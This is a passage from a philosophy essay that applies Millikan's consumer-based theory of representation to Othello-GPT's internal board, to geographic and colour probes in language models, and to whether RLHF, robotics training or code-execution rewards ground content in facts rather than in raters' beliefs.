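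### The board, the moves, or only what is legal?

Even if training confers functions, the states might represent the list of moves, which determines the board, rather than the board itself. But the network's later layers must find legal moves, and these depend only on the current board and whose turn it is. Past moves therefore help explain the network's success only through the board they produced. The edits also favor the board as what is represented, because the predictions follow the altered board even though the list of moves is unchanged. When an edit produces a board that legal play can't reach, there is no legal history for the state to represent.

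A more serious alternative is that the states represent only what determines the legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how networks trained on Othello learn new tasks. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small sample, and looked at the labels the networks then gave to other games. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same label to games that reach the same board, but should not systematically do so for games that reach different boards.

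On scales where 1 is perfect, Vafa and colleagues' transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict moves had not helped. Networks were more likely to treat different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. In another test, the researchers trained Mamba, a network with a different design, to output the board. It often got the board wrong, but its wrong boards frequently had the right set of legal moves.

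These results concern how a network learns, but a consumer-based theory depends on how the network's existing layers use their states. The later layers produce the list of legal moves, and to do so they need information about the discs. In the opening example, marking d4 as Black's has to remove two moves and add a third, and it can do so only in combination with the discs on the other squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that errors remained close to zero when several such edits were made at once. A code for legal moves alone would be unlikely to behave this way.

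The board is the better candidate for the content, although many discs make no difference to the legal moves in a given position, which is a reason to doubt that their codes mean anything at that moment. Li and colleagues measured how much each square contributed to a prediction, and the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. But a disc that has no effect in one position may determine whether a move is legal in another, and one simple rule covers both cases. Vafa and colleagues show that the code has a narrow range of uses and that the model doesn't readily draw on it when trained on a new task. Millikan does not require a wider range, since a bee's dance is about nectar even though bees cannot use it to find water.

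Other evidence concerns how the network arrives at its board. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, identified in earlier work, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This local rule can be wrong, because those discs change colour only if the line ends in the right kind of disc. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found "bags of heuristics" of this sort in Othello-GPT as support for their view that the network lacks a coherent world model.

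On a consumer-based account, the producer can be messy. Millikan requires it to have some systematic way of making its icons vary with the world, and many local rules can together provide one. Unlike the scrambled waggle code, each of these rules exploits a real feature of the game. The rules would count against the board being an icon if they produced predictions directly from moves, without using the board. The late-game shortcuts may do this, but the edits show that the model does not bypass the board in general.

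On Millikan's account, an internal board is false when the arrangement of discs that the mapping rule assigns to it differs from the actual one. A network can predict the next move poorly without having a false board. If a random game opens with d3, a network that gave d3 a probability of only 1/4 has made no mistake about the board. A probe can also disagree with the true board because it misread the activations, rather than because the icon is false. The predictions that the later layers produce can help distinguish these two cases. Suppose a probe reads d4 as Black's in the opening position. The internal board was probably false if the network also predicts f6, but the probe is more likely to be at fault if the network still predicts d3 and c4.

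### Do the square codes form a map?

On a structural theory, it matters whether relations among the codes for squares mirror the layout of the board, for example whether neighbouring squares have similar codes. Nothing so far has required this. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes and saw a shape somewhat like the board's grid, which was clearer than the shape from an untrained network.

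Lee and colleagues measured this with a probe that separates a code for each square from a code for what occupies it. About 60% of the codes closest to a square's own belonged to squares next to it on the board. Differences in row and column explained 54% of the variation in similarity between codes. To check that the probe had not created the pattern, they also trained it on artificial activations made from random vectors for the same boards, and the figure was 24%. With randomly coloured boards, it was 3%.

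The match is therefore partly due to the network. But Lee and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the network uses this structure, and the neurons in layer 5 give some reason to doubt that it does. A neuron that detects whether f6 is a legal move along a diagonal depends on three facts, namely that f6 is empty, e5 is the opponent's and d4 is the player's own. It can take these as separate inputs, whether or not the code for e5 resembles the code for f6. That the three squares lie in a line may be built into the neuron's connections, with no counterpart among the codes.

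On present evidence, the layout of the codes resembles the ordering of vervet alarm calls by the height of the predator. The match is real, but nobody has shown that the model's predictions depend on it. One could adapt Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test by distorting the similarities among the square codes while keeping each square readable, then checking whether the predictions get worse. If they did, the internal board would begin to look like a map in Shea's sense as well as an icon in Millikan's.

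### Criteria that leave out history

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer criteria that experimenters can test directly. Let *w* be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, *f*₁ the network's computation up to some layer, and *g* a simple readout such as a linear probe. Let φ be a simple function that gives the relevant features of the world. The layer contains a world model if

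*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

For Othello-GPT, *w* is the state of the game, α gives the list of moves and φ gives the arrangement of discs. The board read from the activations must at least approximately match the board worked out from the game.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is *learned* if no equally simple readout could recover it directly from the input. It is *emergent* if no simple readout could recover it from the output. It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines all of it.

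Othello-GPT does well on most of these. Probes of an untrained network perform poorly, which suggests that the board can't simply be read off the input. Different boards can have the same legal moves, so the output does not generally reveal the board. The edits show that the internal board plays a causal role. It is not causally complete, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that the network also uses a variety of brittle heuristics.

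A chance duplicate of the trained network would meet these criteria equally well, since none of them depends on the network's history. The researcher chooses φ, and that choice sets the standard by which the internal board is right or wrong. For Millikan, the standard has to come from how the later layers came to succeed. If training counts as selection, that history supplies the standard, and the internal board is an icon wherever the later layers rely on it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and credits the network with a "systematic understanding" of Othello. Being an icon would not be enough to support that claim, since a bee's dance is also an icon.

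Millikan's conditions are also weaker in that they do not require the information an icon carries to be hard to read from the producer's input. A state that only passed on what was already plain in the input could still be an icon, provided its consumer had succeeded by relying on it.

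## Do models trained on ordinary text map the world or only the text?

Othello-GPT learned from lists of legal moves in one small game. Ordinary text covers many subjects, mixes fact with fiction and error, and has statistical patterns that partly mirror the world. People write "Warsaw" near "Poland" more often than near "Peru", and they probably name neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones. So if a language model's internal states match the positions of real cities, that may be only because they match how people use the cities' names.

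### Maps of places and colours

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such a match in the base Llama-2 models, which had only learned to predict text and had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places and events through each model and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe. Let *A* be a table with one row of activations per name, and let *Y* hold the true latitudes and longitudes, or the dates. The probe is the set of weights *W* that minimises

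‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term measures how far the predicted coordinates are from the true ones. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) reports that the probes could read locations and dates from certain layers, and that activity along one dimension followed the order of events in time. He also describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional scheme of perceived colour. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant.

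*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats probing results as compelling evidence that a model's internal states carry information about the world. The states probably do, but a state that matched only the statistics of city names would also carry information about cities, because those statistics do.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the underlying doubt with an imagined octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. The octopus can send a sensible reply about coconuts, but they argue that it has no way of connecting the word with coconuts. Some authors cite structural matches to answer this argument. Williams thinks a match alone doesn't answer it, but a match that the model exploits might.

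### From a match to a map

A model's states could match real colours by coincidence or as a by-product. If the states match the statistics of colour words, and those statistics match the colours, then the states match the colours too, even if only the statistics matter to what the model does. To rule this out, Williams applies Shea's two conditions for exploiting a match. Later processing has to respond to relations among the internal states, and success at the system's task has to depend on how well those relations match the world.

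A language model's later layers might not use the distances and directions that researchers find among its activations, just as vervets ignore the ordering of their alarm calls.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, provide evidence that the models respond to at least some of them. They gave models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters prompts that named the capital of one country and asked for the capital of another. Partway through the network, the state for the answer would have produced "Poland". The network then added a particular vector to it, and the output became "Warsaw". When the researchers added this vector in other prompts, a state that would have produced "China" produced "Beijing" instead, and one for "Somalia" produced "Mogadishu". Williams reports that the edit had no effect in 37% of cases and often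 made the right capital more likely without making it the model's answer.

One can write the successful cases in the same form as the equation for the bee dance. If *x* is the state for a country, *v* the added vector and *I* a mapping rule, then

*I*(*x* + *v*) = the capital of *I*(*x*).

But *I* might pair states with words rather than with countries and cities. The operation on the right would then take the word "Poland" to whichever word usually completes "the capital of Poland is". Merullo and colleagues' edits fit both readings. They also don't show whether the model gets the vector by comparing "France" with "Paris" in the prompt. Williams suggests that it might, but he calls this speculative.

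His second condition is that the things mapped must matter to the system's success at its task. Distances among activations in a frog's brain could, by chance, match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might respond to the distances among its activations. The asteroids would still be irrelevant, because nothing the frog needs to do depends on them. Applying this condition to a language model requires knowing what the model's task is.

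Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so most people still write "Warsaw", and nobody retrains the model. The model's answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

Williams uses a model's training history to determine which of the two tasks it has, much as Shea and Millikan use an animal's history to determine what its behaviour is for. The penalty in pre-training depends only on how well a model predicts the next token, so the model receives no extra penalty for predicting a common continuation that is false. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. When people reject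 an answer because it is false, its falsity influences how the model is trained. Williams concludes that a purely pre-trained model has the task of predicting text, while one that has gone through RLHF can also have the task of giving true answers.

However, the task doesn't determine what the internal map represents. A purely pre-trained model could use accurate geography to predict text, as Othello-GPT uses a board to predict moves. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capital and then change its answer. Or it might rely directly on which words go together, without using the real capital at all.

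### Editing the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether a model's map of places affects its answers. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They then moved a city's activations towards or away from the values the probe associated with its true coordinates, and asked the models which country the city was in. Moving the activations away made the answers much worse, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the models were already performing near their best.

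Williams sees two gaps in this evidence. First, Chen and colleagues scored the answers against real geography, but neither model had gone through RLHF, so on his account success for these models means predicting likely words. Second, the experiment varied only the match to real coordinates. Since word statistics partly mirror geography, an edit that spoils this match probably also spoils the match to word statistics, and either could explain why the answers got worse.

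He therefore proposes an experiment that changes the two matches separately. It needs cases where real capitals and word statistics favor different cities. Australia is one, since its capital is Canberra but the word "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney". One edit would improve the match to real capitals by giving Canberra the same relation to Australia in the model's activations that Warsaw has to Poland. Another would improve the match to word statistics by putting Sydney in that position instead. Researchers would then measure which edit made the actual next tokens more probable over many texts, for a purely pre-trained model, or which led to more true answers, for a model with RLHF. The edit that helped more would indicate which match the model exploits.

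The experiment would be informative, but a result favoring real capitals would not completely rule out word statistics. Even if "Sydney" is the word that appears most often with "Australia", "Canberra" is surely the most common ending of "the capital of Australia is". A model could learn this more specific pattern without tracking capitals, and the edits can't distinguish the pattern from the facts where the two agree. Popular misconceptions would make better test cases, because in those cases even the most specific phrasing usually has a false ending.

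### Facts or the raters' beliefs?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training after pre-training gives some of a model's internal states the function of tracking facts. In their simplified case, judges compare pairs of answers and choose whichever contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. An algorithm then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that help the model do well persist because they carry information about how things are. A model that sometimes invents things can still have such states, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

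The model is connected to most facts only through text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have told them. Williams is more cautious about such links, because people constantly write about things that are absent, long past or imaginary.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that the later training could make the difference between having content and lacking it, because that training is comparatively marginal and pre-training accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressiveness are separate matters, and that many simple organisms have internal states with content. By Millikan's standards they are right, since even a beaver's splash is an icon. But preference training can confer a function only on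 states that it helped to create or keep. If pre-training built a map of capitals and the judges never saw a question that depended on it, their preferences do not explain why the map is there.

Grindrod also argues that pre-training alone doesn't give a model functions that concern the world. A model could learn to continue text in an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing, and it would predict the next word just as well. Prediction therefore doesn't always require tracking a world, but tracking one could still explain success when a model learns from ordinary text. On Millikan's theory, what matters is what accounted for the successes that actually occurred, and text about Poland comes from people who deal with Poland.

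*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses theories like Millikan's to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of the model's outputs. The paper does not conclude that the models are incompetent, because it holds that understanding, at least, does not require states directed at the world.

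The difference between facts and beliefs matters in the Warsaw case because raters who had not heard about the move would reward "Warsaw" and reject "Kraków". If raters judge 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 50 of the questions, a model that always matches their beliefs is rewarded 1,000 times, while one that always matches the facts is rewarded only 950 times. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry no matter how much the pellet looks like a fly, but a model that repeats its raters' mistake still gets the full reward.

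Defenders of the post-training argument could answer that the raters' beliefs are mostly true for a reason. If raters look up the answers in reliable sources, a fuller explanation of the rewards has to mention the facts. Millikan requires an explanation to cover only most past successes, so a few mistaken raters needn't matter. But on her theory, what a state represents also depends on what it had to match for its use to succeed. If success means a rater's approval, matching the rater's belief was always enough, so the objection seems stronger than the reply.

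Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, locates the difficulty in whose contact with the world drives selection. When a frog's detector misfires, the frog goes without food. When a language model gives a false answer, a rater compares the answer with their own beliefs, and only the resulting score enters the model's training. The rater has dealt with the world, and the model's connection to it derives from the rater's.

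Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. It will keep doing so until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. Cojocariu infers that the model's states vary with text about a world and not with the world itself.

If Millikan is right about error, a model that fails to update when the world changes can still be about the world, but wrong. Someone who was at sea when Poland moved its capital, and who still thinks it is Warsaw, has a false belief about Poland, not a true one about old newspapers. Cojocariu also objects that a frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, while a model has only a distant causal link to the fires and flies that people write about. This would be a problem for a theory like Neander's,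 on which content depends on what a state detects. Millikan's theory doesn't require a live connection, because it allows a true icon to have the wrong sort of cause. It also allows an icon's producer and consumer to be different animals. Cojocariu's remaining point, about borrowed standards, again depends on whether a rater's approval can stand in for the facts.

### Rewards that come from the world

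A reward that didn't depend on anyone's opinion would remove the gap between belief and fact, but attaching a robot to a language model doesn't by itself provide one. In SayCan, for example, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. The language model gets no further training on whether the robot succeeds, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states represent.

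In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such systems with newer ones whose training combines perception and action. Their examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that at least some of the models' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that have the right effect on the world.

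The reward determines how far this answers the human-beliefs objection. If a robot is rewarded only when its gripper lifts a cup, an internal state that misrepresents the cup's location leads to failure whatever anyone believes. This is close to the frog's situation. If the robot learns only to copy movements that a person has recorded, the standard of success is the person's behaviour. That standard is still more closely connected to the world than a rater's opinion is, since the recorded movements had to work on real cups.

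Coelho Mollo and Millière do not discuss rewards that come from running a model's code, but their reasoning extends to such rewards. In the programming language Python, `round(2.5)` gives 2, although many people would expect 3. A rater who expected 3 might reward a program that relied on that answer, but a test that ran the program and compared its output with the correct result would reject it. Internal states that track Python's rounding would then persist because of how Python rounds numbers, not how people think it does.

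This answers the objection only for facts about how programs behave. People usually write the tests, and a test that wrongly required 3 would reward the error. An automatic check against a list of stored answers is no better than a rater, since a list that still has "Warsaw" for Poland only records what its author believed. Running code can't establish which city is the capital of Poland unless the program uses an outside source.

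Such training may also produce content that people find hard to name. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could have "alien" contents that track whatever matters for prediction, reward or control but don't match human concepts. For instance, a model that learns from tests might have a state that corresponds to "will pass the tests" but none that corresponds to "is correct", since the two would differ only when the tests are badly written.

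They also ask which part of an agentic system would have the content, since such systems may combine several models with memory and software tools. Millikan's method would be to look for the producer and consumer of each state, wherever they are in the system. A note that one model writes to an external memory and another model reads could be an icon if training had shaped the two models to cooperate.

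### What the outputs mean

Grindrod uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that a model's sentences could be about Poland even if none of its internal states were. In her theory, the *stabilising function* of a form of words is the effect that keeps speakers and hearers using it. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, which they do by mapping onto states of affairs. A particular sentence gets its function from the history of the forms it reproduces, not from a mental state that accompanies it.

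Grindrod must then explain why a model's sentences belong to that history when an ant's tracks do not. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", the past use of those words doesn't explain the marks. But past use helps explain why a language model produces a sentence, because pre-training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the words. Grindrod denies that the same holds for a very simple model that picks each word from the one before it, since such a shallow analysis will probably miss those factors. Yet even the simple model writes "York" after "New" because people have successfully used the two words together to talk about a city, so the difference may be one of degree.

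A second theory, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, gives Grindrod a similar result with a clearer limit. Evans distinguishes people who know a thing directly and add to the information that goes with its name from people who only use the name and draw on that information. Everyone alive today is in the second group with respect to Aristotle, and Grindrod puts language models in that group for every name they use.

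Coelho Mollo and Millière take the opposite approach to Grindrod and derive the meaning of a model's outputs from the content of the internal states that cause them. The two views differ over a model whose states track only text. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, such a model's sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" would still be false on Grindrod's view, because the words are English and English speakers use them to refer to that country and city.
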